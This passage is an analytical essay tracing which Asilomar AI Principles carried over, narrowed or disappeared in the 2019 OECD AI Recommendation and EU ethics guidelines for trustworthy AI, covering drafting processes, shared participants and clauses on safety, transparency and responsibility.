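# Which Asilomar AI Principles survived into the OECD AI Principles and the EU guidelines for trustworthy AI

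## The three texts and how survival is judged

Most of the clauses on present-day AI in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) have counterparts in two official texts from 2019. These are the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* and the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission. On very advanced AI, the EU guidelines have only a short, disputed passage that corresponds to the Asilomar clauses, and the OECD Recommendation has almost nothing.

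Lists of ethical principles for AI became common in the second half of the 2010s. Companies, governments, universities and charities wrote them, often as an alternative or a prelude to law. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) places the Asilomar list among the earliest that addressed the public, and repeats critics' complaint that voluntary principles help developers sidestep regulation. The OECD and EU texts came two years after Asilomar, from official processes whose mandates affect what can fairly count as survival.

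### The Asilomar list

The MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. In January 2017 the institute held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. Asilomar was already known in science policy for a 1975 meeting, where some 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met to set safety conditions for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. A year later the US National Institutes of Health built the scientists' containment rules into its funding guidelines.

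The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the AI list was drawn up in several rounds. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, listed the views they found, and shortened the list by looking for overlaps. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees and revised the list heavily in response. At Asilomar, small breakout groups discussed the result and proposed new principles, better wordings and, in several cases, rival versions of the same principle. In a final survey, the organisers asked all the attendees how far they supported each version of each principle. Twenty-three principles had the support of at least 90% of participants. According to Gizmodo, the organisers deliberately set this threshold high, and the discussions were often contentious. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid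 an AI Apocalypse* quotes Patrick Lin, an attendee who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, describing the meeting as standard-setting in a field with "no cohesive identity".

The 90% figure measures support for the wording of each principle. It is weaker evidence of agreement about what the wording meant, and a high threshold probably favours sentences that people with quite different worries can all accept. Principle 19, which advises people to "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", is an example. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed the list, agreed with it as scientific caution. But he disliked what he saw as a hint that superhuman AI was close, and thought job loss and terrorist misuse were more pressing. Another signatory, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, instead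 concluded from the principle that safety researchers should assume AI will become as capable as it can be, and prepare for that.

Blue and Hogan object instead to who was invited. Leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs attended, along with experts in economics, law, ethics and philosophy, but the public had no part in the drafting. Blue and Hogan regard the conference as a way to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future from catastrophe should be a priority now. Whether or not that is fair to everyone who attended, 90% agreement within an invited group shows little about what anyone else thought.

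The principles fall into three parts. *Research issues* (principles 1 to 5) covers the purpose and funding of research, contact between researchers and policy-makers, a cooperative research culture, and avoiding races in which teams cut corners on safety. *Ethics and values* (6 to 18) is the longest part. Its topics include safety, transparency, privacy, shared prosperity, human control, the danger of an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and value alignment, which means designing a system so that its goals and behaviour match human values.

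*Longer-term issues* (19 to 23) holds the five principles on very advanced AI:

- Principle 19, capability caution, is the one that Weld and Yampolskiy read so differently.
- Principle 20, importance, treats advanced AI as a possible turning point in the history of life on Earth, to be managed with matching care and resources.
- Principle 21, risks, calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of AI's dangers, especially catastrophic or existential ones. An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term potential.
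- Principle 22 would place strict safety and control measures on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, so that each generation is better at making the next. It applies the same measures to systems that copy themselves.
- Principle 23, common good, reserves superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most kinds of intellectual work, for widely shared ethical ideals and the benefit of all humanity.

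### The OECD Recommendation

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a body through which governments, 36 of them in 2019, compare policies and agree on common standards. Its work on AI began with a foresight forum in 2016 and an international conference in 2017. In May 2018 its Committee on Digital Economy Policy decided to bring experts together to work out what a set of AI principles should cover. The stated aim was "to foster trust in and adoption of AI", so the OECD wanted principles that would help people trust AI enough to use it.

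The expert group, known as AIGO, had more than fifty members from governments, industry, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. It met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February 2019. The committee then drew up the draft Recommendation from AIGO's output document, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. Either the experts or the officials could therefore have dropped an Asilomar idea.

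Ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. All 36 OECD members signed up, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to the OECD announcement in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Malta and Ukraine joined later. In June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD text. The OECD revised the Recommendation in 2023 and 2024, so a comparison with the EU guidelines of spring 2019 should use only the 2019 wording.

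The text has two halves. The first contains five principles for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI":

1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
2. human-centred values and fairness
3. transparency and explainability
4. robustness, security and safety
5. accountability

The second half of the OECD text contains five recommendations to governments, on investment in research; digital infrastructure and data sharing; a policy environment that helps systems move from the laboratory into use; skills and the labour market; and international co-operation. Asilomar has no such division, so its clauses on research funding and shared prosperity are in the same list as its clauses on system design. The nearest OECD equivalents to the funding and prosperity clauses are partly in the half for governments.

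### The EU guidelines

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. The 52-member group had to write ethics guidelines and recommend policies and investments. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* came out for public consultation on 18 December 2018. The draft contained five ethical principles: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), human autonomy, justice, and explicability (whether people can understand how a system works and why it reached a decision). Ten practical requirements followed from these principles.

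More than 500 comments arrived, and the group also met representatives of the member states. The final guidelines of 8 April 2019 have four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Beneficence no longer has a heading of its own. The ten requirements became seven:

1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
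4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

Judging by the headings, most of the reduction came from merging related requirements. Robustness was combined with safety, for example, and privacy with data governance. Only societal and environmental well-being has no direct predecessor among the draft's ten headings.

The EU guidelines also include an assessment list, a layer below the requirements, that developers and deployers can use to check their own systems. The European Commission opened it to a trial by outside organisations from June to December 2019, and the expert group issued a revised version in July 2020. The Asilomar principles have no equivalent. The draft EU guidelines say they are not meant to offer "yet another list of core values and principles" and instead concentrate on putting such values into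 practice.

### Addressees and legal force

Many of the Asilomar principles don't specify who should act on them. For example, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided" doesn't specify whether soldiers, ministers or engineers are responsible for avoiding it. The principles that do name someone usually name the people who make the technology, such as "teams developing AI systems" in principle 5 and "designers and builders" in principle 9. Principle 3 mentions policy-makers as partners in conversation with researchers.

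The OECD was far more careful to specify who should act. Most duties in the first half of its text fall on "AI actors", which it defined as those with an active role in the life of a system, including the organisations and individuals that deploy or operate it. The second half is for governments. The EU expert group wrote for everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, including governments, because they too build and use such systems. It kept its advice on regulation for its second report. An Asilomar clause that only states could carry out would therefore have fitted better in the OECD text than in the EU one.

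None of the three texts is legally binding, but they differ considerably in standing. The Asilomar list is an open letter that anyone may sign, and the Future of Life Institute counts 5,720 signatures. It came closest to official status in California, which, according to TechTarget's reference article *Asilomar AI Principles*, endorsed the principles in 2018. Another resolution of support, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), died after being referred to a judiciary committee.

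The OECD Recommendation is the only one of the three texts that national governments negotiated and adopted. The OECD says its recommendations have "great moral force" in practice, and that adherents are expected to do their utmost to implement them. Members that do not intend to comply usually abstain. No member stayed out in 2019, which gives the text some political weight. Every sentence had to suit governments as far apart as those of the United States, France and Turkey, which probably explains some of the text's caution.

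The EU guidelines fall somewhere between the other two texts in official standing. The draft carried a notice that it was not an official Commission document, and the Commission kept its distance from the final version too. In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a communication published the same day, it welcomed the group's work as "valuable input for its policy-making" and said that it supported the seven requirements. It endorsed only those requirements, which do not include the passage on longer-term concerns, so the little that survived in that passage never became the Commission's stated position.

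### Four verdicts

"Survived" can mean anything from a near-copy to a faint resemblance, so comparing clauses requires fixed terms. A simple test case is Principle 6, which reads in part, "AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime". The right-hand column of the table gives invented clauses that illustrate each verdict.

| Verdict | Test | What a later clause on safety might look like |
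|---|---|---|
| Carried over | The later text states the same duty with similar scope | AI systems should be safe and secure for as long as they operate |
| Narrowed | Part of the duty remains, or it remains in weaker form | Developers should check that a system is safe before they release it |
| Recast | The concern remains, but the duty falls on someone else or serves another aim | Governments should fund safety research to make their industries more competitive |
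| Dropped | No clause states the duty or names the concern | None |

Under the OECD clause, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". This is the same duty as in Asilomar Principle 6, over the same span, so the principle counts as carried over. It also counts as carried over into the EU guidelines, which require technical robustness and safety. Principle 6 includes the words "verifiably so where applicable and feasible", and the European Commission, summarising the EU requirement, also wrote of systems that are "verifiably safe at every step". The OECD clause has no such phrase. It provides instead for traceable records and continuous risk management, so a strict reader could call the principle narrowed on that point.

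Judgements about survival depend partly on the length of the documents. The Asilomar principles are mostly one sentence each, whereas the EU draft ran to about thirty pages, and a longer text offers more places to find a match. A thin clause on personal data in either later text may only mean that other rules already covered the subject. The OECD designed its Recommendation to complement its existing standards on privacy, digital security and responsible business conduct, and the EU expert group assumed that its readers were already obeying the law, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. This explanation does not apply to the longer-term principles, because no comparable body of rules existed for superintelligence or recursive self-improvement.

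Similar wording also doesn't prove that one text drew on another. Safety, privacy and human dignity were common concerns long before 2017, and the Asilomar organisers started from other people's reports, so two texts may resemble each other because they share earlier sources. The OECD's preamble cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and several of the organisation's earlier instruments, and mentions AI work in other forums without naming any. The Commission traced the EU guidelines in particular to two European bodies, its advisory group on ethics in science and the Fundamental Rights Agency. A claim that a clause came from Asilomar needs stronger evidence, such as a citation, a drafter who took part in both processes, or an intermediate document that borrowed from the Asilomar principles and was used in drafting the later text.

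## How the Asilomar principles reached the OECD and EU drafters

The EU expert group used the Asilomar principles mostly through a summary by other people. It cited them in a footnote to its draft, and took its own ethical principles from a paper that had drawn on them. The evidence that the OECD used them is weaker. OECD staff knew of the Asilomar principles by 2019, and two people who had attended the Asilomar conference later served on AIGO, the expert group that scoped the OECD principles. But the OECD's published history of its Recommendation doesn't mention Asilomar.

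### How AI4People merged six lists

AI4People was a project to prepare ethical recommendations on AI for Europe. It began in February 2018 under Atomium-EISMD, a European institute for science, media and democracy, and Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher, chaired its committee of twelve experts. So many organisations had already published principles that the committee thought another list would be redundant. Instead, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, pooled six existing ones:

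- the Asilomar principles
- the Montreal Declaration, which the University of Montreal developed after a public forum in November 2017
- the general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*, a treatise from the engineers' association IEEE, in its second version of December 2017
- a statement of March 2018 by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission
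- five principles for an AI code, from a House of Lords committee report of April 2018
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, a body of companies, academics and civil society groups

Floridi and colleagues took 47 principles from the six lists, including only three of the Partnership's eight tenets. Asilomar supplied eighteen, more than any other list, even though they left out its first five, which concern the conduct of research. Asilomar's clauses on research funding, cooperation and race avoidance therefore could not have reached the EU text by this route.

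Floridi and colleagues then compared the 47 principles with the four commonly used in medical ethics, which are beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. They thought the four covered the 47 well, except that medical ethics had no principle for a technology whose workings are invisible or unintelligible to almost everyone. So they added a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how does the system work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?).

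Floridi and colleagues sorted the principles by reading them and using their judgement. They quoted phrases from the six lists under each heading but did not publish a table assigning all 47 principles to a heading, so it is hard to check their claim that the five "capture the meaning of each of the 47 principles". The table below shows the Asilomar clauses they mentioned and what became of each heading in the EU guidelines.

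| AI4People principle | Asilomar clauses discussed under it | Principle in the final EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Common good (23) | None |
| Non-maleficence | Privacy (12 and 13), arms race (18), capability caution (19), recursive self-improvement (22) | Prevention of harm |
| Autonomy | Human control (16) | Respect for human autonomy |
| Justice | Shared benefit (14), shared prosperity (15) | Fairness |
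| Explicability | Transparency (7 and 8) | Explicability |

Three of the five longer-term principles are in the table, all in altered form. One of them, "capability caution" (Principle 19), appears in the title of the part on non-maleficence. Floridi and colleagues took it to mean caution around "upper limits on future AI capabilities" and grouped it with warnings against misusing AI. But the principle is advice on forecasting for people planning research or policy, and has little to do with misuse.

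Floridi and colleagues also cited recursive self-improvement as a threat that Asilomar had been "quite specific" about, but left out the safety and control measures that Principle 22 requires. They found the six lists unclear on whether the developers or the technology itself should avoid doing harm ("Frankenstein or his monster", as they put it). This criticism is fair for many of the clauses, but Principle 22 is one of the clearer ones, since it at least specifies which systems need controlling.

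Principle 23 changed more. At Asilomar, the "common good" principle restricted superintelligence. Floridi and colleagues cited it as Asilomar's version of the general idea that AI should benefit humanity, next to a House of Lords sentence about all AI. They did not discuss Principle 20, on the importance of advanced AI, or Principle 21, on catastrophic and existential risks, although both were among the eighteen principles they had counted.

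### What the EU expert group took from the synthesis

The AI4People paper came out on 26 November 2018, 22 days before the EU draft. In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence described the AI4People survey, praised the "benefits of convergence", and adopted the same five principles under the same names, crediting the project with proposing and justifying them. Footnote 6 lists the six documents that AI4People had analysed, with the Asilomar principles first. The expert group counted nine principles from the European ethics group and 36 others, which makes 45 instead of 47, but the difference seems unimportant.

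The expert group's documented use of Asilomar was through AI4People's digest. In presenting its five principles, the group cited Asilomar only as one of the documents AI4People had read, and did not quote it. The group also wrote its own account of what each principle required. Under "do no harm" it covered dignity, privacy, safety, security, discrimination, manipulation, political polarisation, the environment and animals. The principle includes privacy and security from AI4People's discussion of non-maleficence but omits the arms race, capability caution and recursive self-improvement, although the draft had a separate passage on longer-term concerns.

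The final guidelines have a shorter acknowledgement. Footnote 24 cites the AI4People paper but doesn't name Asilomar, so anyone reading only the final text would have to look up that paper to find the connection. The four remaining principles still come from the same sources as before, so the shorter footnote doesn't mean the drafters rejected Asilomar.

The headings of the EU text would probably have been the same if AI4People had never read the Asilomar list. Floridi and colleagues found beneficence, non-maleficence, justice and explicability in some form in all six documents. They found autonomy stated explicitly in four, so three would have remained without Asilomar. They credited the arms race, recursive self-improvement and capability caution to Asilomar alone, and the expert group put none of these into its principles.

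### What the OECD is known to have read

The best evidence that the OECD knew of the Asilomar principles is in its book *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019). The chapter *AI policies and initiatives* includes them in a table of about 25 sets of guidelines from outside groups. The text singles out only a few initiatives, including Asilomar, whose principles it describes as being for safe and socially beneficial AI "in the near and longer term", so the OECD had noticed that they also covered the longer term.

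The book's date weakens it as evidence of influence. The chapter mentions the adoption of the Recommendation, so the OECD finished it after the principles were settled. But parts of it look older. The passage on outside initiatives describes the final version of IEEE's treatise as "planned for early 2019", and an earlier passage calls Japan's 2019 presidency of the G20 "upcoming". OECD staff therefore probably wrote some of this material in 2018, before or during AIGO's work. They likely knew of the Asilomar list in time for the drafting, but this does not show that the drafters consulted it.

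The same chapter summarises the themes that the outside guidelines have in common. They include human values and rights, non-discrimination, privacy, safety and security, transparency, and accountability, all of which are in the Recommendation's five principles. They also include skills, access to data and measurement, which match its advice to governments. Very advanced AI is not among the common themes. If the drafters worked from a summary like this one, the longer-term principles were already missing from it because they were the least widely shared.

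The preamble to the OECD's 2019 Recommendation names no outside work on AI. The OECD's background note credits AIGO's experts but names no outside list. AIGO's deliberations became a separate paper, *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, whose abstract highlights a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its lifecycle, but names no outside source. It remains unclear whether the experts had the Asilomar text in front of them at any of their four meetings.

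### People who took part in both

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the conference page, lists more than 150 attendees. At least two of them later joined the 52-member EU expert group.

The obvious link between Asilomar and the EU drafters is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. He helped pay for the Asilomar conference and spoke in its session on superintelligence. He also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. According to CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published*, two of the centre's researchers, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, advised the EU's expert group. People who cared about the longer-term principles therefore had a way to argue for them to the group.

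Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at IBM and the University of Padua, is mentioned less often but was involved at every stage between the Asilomar list and the EU text. Conn lists her on Asilomar's scientific organising committee and on its panel on AI and ethics. She then co-wrote the AI4People paper and joined the EU expert group. Three of her AI4People co-authors were also in the group: Floridi, Virginia Dignum and the roboticist Raja Chatila. Exeter College, Oxford's *Professor Luciano Floridi appointed to the EU Commission High-Level Expert Group* (2018) reports that the Commission appointed Floridi in June 2018, and TU Delft's *Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe appointed in new High-Level Expert Group* announced Dignum's appointment. With four of the paper's thirteen authors as members, it is not surprising that the group adopted the paper's principles within weeks.

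AIGO had a similar number of Asilomar participants. Two of the 55 people on the OECD's membership list are also on Conn's list: Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, and Verity Harding, who co-led DeepMind's ethics and society team. Both were invited experts, while most members represented governments. The Future of Life Institute had no seat, but IEEE, Microsoft and the trade union federation UNI Global Union each had one, and all three had produced or inspired entries in the OECD's table of guidelines. If AIGO's members pressed for ideas from their own organisations, the Asilomar principles were at a disadvantage.

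Nozha Boujemaa, a French computer scientist, and Robert Kroplewski, who represented Poland's digital minister, belonged to both of the later groups, and two Commission officials sat in AIGO. The EU draft, which cited Asilomar in its footnotes, came out between AIGO's second and third meetings, so AIGO's members could have read it with two meetings still to go. Asilomar could therefore have influenced the OECD principles indirectly, though nobody has documented that it did.

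Shared members had the opportunity to pass ideas on, but their membership doesn't show that they did so or that colleagues listened. The two groups had almost the same proportion of shared members, two in 52 and two in 55, yet only the EU group left written proof of using the Asilomar list. Signatures on the Asilomar letter would add little evidence, because a signature may have been added after 2019.

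### Common ancestors

Shared older sources could instead explain most of the resemblance, and the EU draft strongly supports this explanation. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence called fundamental rights the "bedrock" of its ethical principles. In its example, the right to human dignity leads to the principle of autonomy, which requires informed consent in practice. The group cited as a precedent the Oviedo Convention of 1997, a Council of Europe treaty that applied human rights to biology and medicine. It credited four of its five principles to Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook on biomedical ethics first appeared in 1979. Data protection law was another influence independent of Asilomar.

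The OECD could also draw on its own earlier instruments. The preamble to the 2019 Recommendation names nine of them, on subjects from cryptography to small businesses, and the influence of several is visible in the text. The OECD's privacy guidelines date back to 1980, and its earlier Recommendation on managing digital security risk is a more plausible source than Asilomar for the clause asking AI actors to "apply a systematic risk management approach". The recommendations on a fair transition for workers follow a 2016 statement by labour ministers.

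Some of Asilomar's wording had already appeared elsewhere. Under Principle 14, AI technologies should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". The Partnership on AI had the same phrase in its tenets, which the OECD dates to 2016, before the Asilomar conference. The Partnership's first co-chairs were both involved in Asilomar. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was on the organising committee, and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind attended. A later text that echoes Principle 14 might therefore have drawn on the Partnership's tenets instead.

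The Montreal Declaration and the second version of IEEE's treatise came out after Asilomar, so they can't have been sources for its principles, but the 2019 drafters could have taken the same ideas from either of them. Both also had links to Asilomar. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal researcher who helped to develop the Declaration, spoke at the conference, and Kay Firth-Butterfield of IEEE was on the same ethics panel as Rossi.

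Researchers have since counted how common the shared themes are. Yi Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, compared 27 sets of principles and concluded that none was complete enough to replace the others. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (2019), in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, examined 84 documents. They found transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47, and no principle in all 84. (Vayena was also an AI4People author, which may be one reason the categories look familiar.)

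*Principled Artificial Intelligence*, by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues (2020), examined 36 prominent documents. All of them addressed fairness and non-discrimination. Privacy and accountability each appeared in 97%, transparency and explainability in 94%, safety and security in 81%, and human control of technology in 69%. *Worldwide AI ethics*, by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues (2023), reviewed 200 documents and again found that transparency, safety, fairness, privacy and accountability were the most common principles.

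These figures are weaker evidence of common ancestry than they first appear. Most of the documents in Jobin's sample date from after 2016, and Fjeld and colleagues' sample includes the Asilomar principles and both of the 2019 texts. A theme could be common partly because later writers copied it from Asilomar. The older sources are better evidence because nobody writing in 1979 or 1980 could have copied Asilomar. The counts do show that by 2019 a drafter could have picked up transparency or privacy almost anywhere.

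Unusual ideas are better evidence of a text's sources than common ones, because drafters are less likely to have found them elsewhere. Asilomar's most unusual ideas are in its longer-term principles. If either 2019 text had included a clause on recursive self-improvement, the idea would probably have come from Asilomar or the circle of researchers around it. A clause on transparency could easily have come from other sources.

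## Safety, transparency and responsibility

Asilomar Principles 6 to 9 cover safety, finding out why a system caused harm, explanations in court, and the responsibility of designers. All four have counterparts in the OECD and EU texts of 2019, but only the safety principle kept roughly its original form in both.

| Asilomar principle | OECD Recommendation (2019) | EU guidelines (2019) |
|---|---|---|
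| 6. Safety | Carried over, apart from the call for verification | Carried over |
| 7. Failure transparency | Narrowed | Carried over |
| 8. Judicial transparency | Recast | Recast |
| 9. Responsibility | Recast | Recast |

The OECD and EU texts contain far more procedure than the Asilomar principles, which describe what AI systems and their designers should be like but mostly don't specify what anyone should do to achieve this. The EU's change was deliberate, according to Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated its expert group. The group feared that signing up to voluntary guidelines without practical steps could become an "empty PR-exercise" (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*).

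### Safety (Principle 6)

Asilomar Principle 6 calls for AI systems that stay safe and secure for as long as they operate, and for verification of this "where applicable and feasible". The OECD Principles and the EU guidelines both kept the requirement for lifelong safety and security. The OECD text is more specific about the circumstances. Under clause 1.4, a system should work properly "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". For example, the maker of a delivery drone should plan for strong winds and for customers who overload it. Principle 6 doesn't mention misuse, although Principle 9 does.

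The OECD also set what sounds like a lower standard than Asilomar's, that systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". No machine is perfectly safe, so this probably clarifies the Asilomar wording more than it weakens it. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, a web page explaining the clause, notes that consumer protection law and similar rules already identify which risks are unreasonable. Governments must then decide how far those rules apply to AI. This connects the clause to enforceable law, but it doesn't help much with a new kind of system that no existing rule fits.

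The OECD largely left out verification, which means showing that a system meets a stated requirement. An engineer might prove mathematically that a railway signalling program can never send two trains onto the same stretch of track, or might run tests with a pass mark set in advance. In both cases the system can fail the check, and an outsider can in principle repeat it. The OECD lists "verification and validation" as a phase in the life of an AI system, but only in its definitions, and no clause makes anyone responsible for showing that a system passed.

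Clause 1.4 of the OECD Principles relies on traceability (keeping records of data, processes and decisions) and continuous risk management. The OECD describes risk management as identifying, assessing, prioritising and mitigating whatever could go wrong. This process does not itself set a level of safety that a system must reach. A company could identify a hazard, judge it unlikely, record its reasoning and release a system that nobody had shown to be safe. Under Asilomar Principle 6, someone could at least ask the company to demonstrate that the system was safe or explain why it was not feasible to do so.

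Verification is often not feasible for systems that learn from data, so its absence from the OECD text is a limited loss. Nobody can write down exactly what every pedestrian looks like, so nobody can prove that a car's camera system will always recognise one. Risk management still works in such cases, and it continues after release, when roads, weather and users change. It was probably more useful than verification for most systems in use in 2019. The OECD text is weaker than the Asilomar one where a precise requirement exists, because that is where verification matters most.

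EU requirement 1.2 kept more of both approaches. The full guidelines, which the European Commission publishes, divide it into four topics:

- *Resilience to attack and security* covers tampering with training data, theft of the model, and attacks on the software and hardware underneath.
- *Fallback plan and general safety* concerns what happens when something goes wrong. A system might switch from a statistical method to fixed rules, or stop until a human operator tells it to continue.
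- *Accuracy* includes an honest account of errors. Where a system can't avoid occasional mistakes, it should indicate how likely they are.
- *Reliability and reproducibility* means that a system works properly across a range of situations and behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions.

Reproducibility is the closest of these to Asilomar's "verifiably", since it is hard to verify a claim about a system that behaves differently each time. The expert group's most useful addition is the fallback plan, which covers systems that fail to stay safe as Principle 6 requires. The OECD added a similar clause, on overriding and decommissioning systems, only in 2024. The EU guidelines also link the level of safety measures to a system's capabilities, which matters mainly for very advanced AI.

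### Failure transparency (Principle 7)

Principle 7 reads, "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." The Future of Life Institute did not specify who should keep the evidence, who may ask for it or who should investigate.

The OECD clause closest to Principle 7 covers traceability. AI actors should be able to trace the datasets, processes and decisions in a system's life, so that people can analyse its outcomes and respond to inquiries. This is more practical than Principle 7 because it specifies who has the duty and the duty starts before any harm. The timing matters because investigators cannot recover training data that a company deleted before an accident.

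A record of what a system did may not reveal why it did it. The OECD therefore separates traceability from explainability. Traceability concerns records about the data, such as where it came from and how it was cleaned, and these need not include the data itself. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that swerves into a barrier and kills its passengers. Good records could show which software was running, what the cameras recorded and when the car began to turn. If a sensor had failed, that would probably be enough to explain the crash. If the car's neural network had misread an ordinary stretch of road, investigators would know that it had, but they might never find out why. The OECD therefore narrowed Principle 7, keeping the call for evidence but dropping the expectation that it will always explain the harm.

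The EU expert group's guidelines are close enough to Asilomar Principle 7, on failure transparency, to count as carrying it over. Under requirement 1.4, organisations should document their data, labelling and algorithms, as well as the system's decisions, so that people can find out why a decision was wrong. Requirement 1.7 adds auditability, which the European Commission describes as enabling "the assessment of algorithms, data and design processes". An investigator could therefore examine the system as well as its documentation, but could still fail to find the cause if the system is too hard to understand.

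Critics thought Principle 7 was too weak from the start. It applies only after an AI system has caused harm, so it depends on someone noticing the harm. Within weeks of the conference, Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, called Principles 7 and 8 "much too narrow". He argued that people will fail to notice much of what advanced AI does, because its actions will be too subtle and complicated. Robbins found a similar difficulty in ordinary lending, where someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm may not know that anything went wrong, and so may not know to ask for an explanation.

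Both later texts partly address this. The OECD wanted people to know when they are interacting with an AI system, including at work, whether or not it has harmed them. The EU guidelines extend transparency to the business model behind a system, including an organisation's reasons for using it. This is closer to what Hibbard wanted, though he was thinking of far more powerful systems.

### Judicial transparency (Principle 8)

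Under Principle 8, any involvement of an autonomous system in a judicial decision should come with "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority". The principle applies only to courts, but it covers even a score that a judge only glances at, and it has no exception for systems that are hard to explain. The explanation has to satisfy an authority, such as an appeal court, and the defendant may never see it.

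Robbins saw no reason to single out courts, since medical and policing decisions matter just as much, and neither of the 2019 texts does so. Clause 1.3 of the OECD Recommendation applies to AI systems in general. People affected by a system should be able to understand its outcome, and those it affects badly should be able to challenge it using "plain and easy-to-understand information on the factors, and the logic" behind it. Under EU requirement 1.4, by contrast, it should be possible to demand a suitable explanation of how a system reached its decision when the system has a significant impact on people's lives. The explanation should be timely and suit its recipient, who might be a layperson, a regulator or a researcher.

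The purpose of the explanation changed along with its scope, from letting an authority check the machine under Principle 8 to letting the person affected object under the OECD clause. Robbins gives an argument for the Asilomar version. Suppose a bank's algorithm refuses a loan because of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. The applicant can understand this reason but, unlike someone who knows lending, probably can't tell whether her ratio is bad enough to justify the refusal. So Robbins argues that if the aim is to keep people in control of the algorithm, the explanation should go to the person using it.

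This argument is right about judging the reasons, but the applicant is often better placed to correct the facts, such as whether she has the debt. Robbins accepts that contesting wrong decisions is a separate aim that may justify telling her. The EU guidelines serve both purposes more clearly than the OECD text because they also provide for independent audits of systems that affect fundamental rights.

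The OECD clause is weaker than Principle 8, the rule for courts, in one respect. It requires information to be "appropriate to the context, and consistent with the state of art", so a court with an opaque system could reply that nobody knew how to explain such systems any better. Principle 8 does not allow that defence. The principle counts as recast in both the OECD and EU texts because their clauses protect a different group of people and set weaker requirements.

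The wider claim to an explanation probably didn't come from Asilomar. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and many readers found in it a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions with serious effects, though Robbins notes that some scholars dispute this reading. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for "intelligible machines" the same year. In Robbins's collection of similar principles, the closest match to the OECD's wording is from 2018, when the Public Voice, a project of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called for people to have access to "the factors, the logic, and techniques" behind an AI decision about them. The OECD clause also lists factors and logic, in that order. This is better evidence for the Public Voice as a source than anything in the clause is for Asilomar, though it doesn't prove borrowing.

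### Responsibility (Principle 9)

Asilomar Principle 9 describes the designers and builders of advanced AI systems as "stakeholders in the moral implications of their use, misuse, and actions", with a responsibility and an opportunity to shape those implications. The OECD text uses "stakeholder" more broadly, for everyone whom an AI system involves or affects. Under its clause 1.5, a narrower group, AI actors, should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respecting the OECD's other principles, according to their roles and the context.

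The OECD clause covers more people than Principle 9. An employer who buys software to sort job applications counts as an AI actor, though it did not design or build the software. An OECD page on AI risks summarises the principle as one about "those who deploy AI". But the OECD clause concerns proper functioning, which is narrower than the moral implications covered by Principle 9. Suppose a company sells an accurate face-recognition system to a police force, which uses it to follow journalists. The system functions properly, but Principle 9 gives its designers a share of the responsibility for that use. Under the OECD text, a critic would have to argue that the company had failed to respect human rights, a separate OECD principle, and the company could reply that its role ended with the sale.

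The OECD clause also does not settle who should pay for damage. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* treats accountability, responsibility and liability as related but different ideas, whose meanings vary between languages and cultures.

EU requirement 1.7 has much more detail. Smuha lists its four parts as auditability, minimising and reporting negative impacts, trade-offs, and redress. In the guidelines these become fairly concrete:

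- Internal or external auditors should be able to examine a system, though a company doesn't always have to publish its trade secrets.
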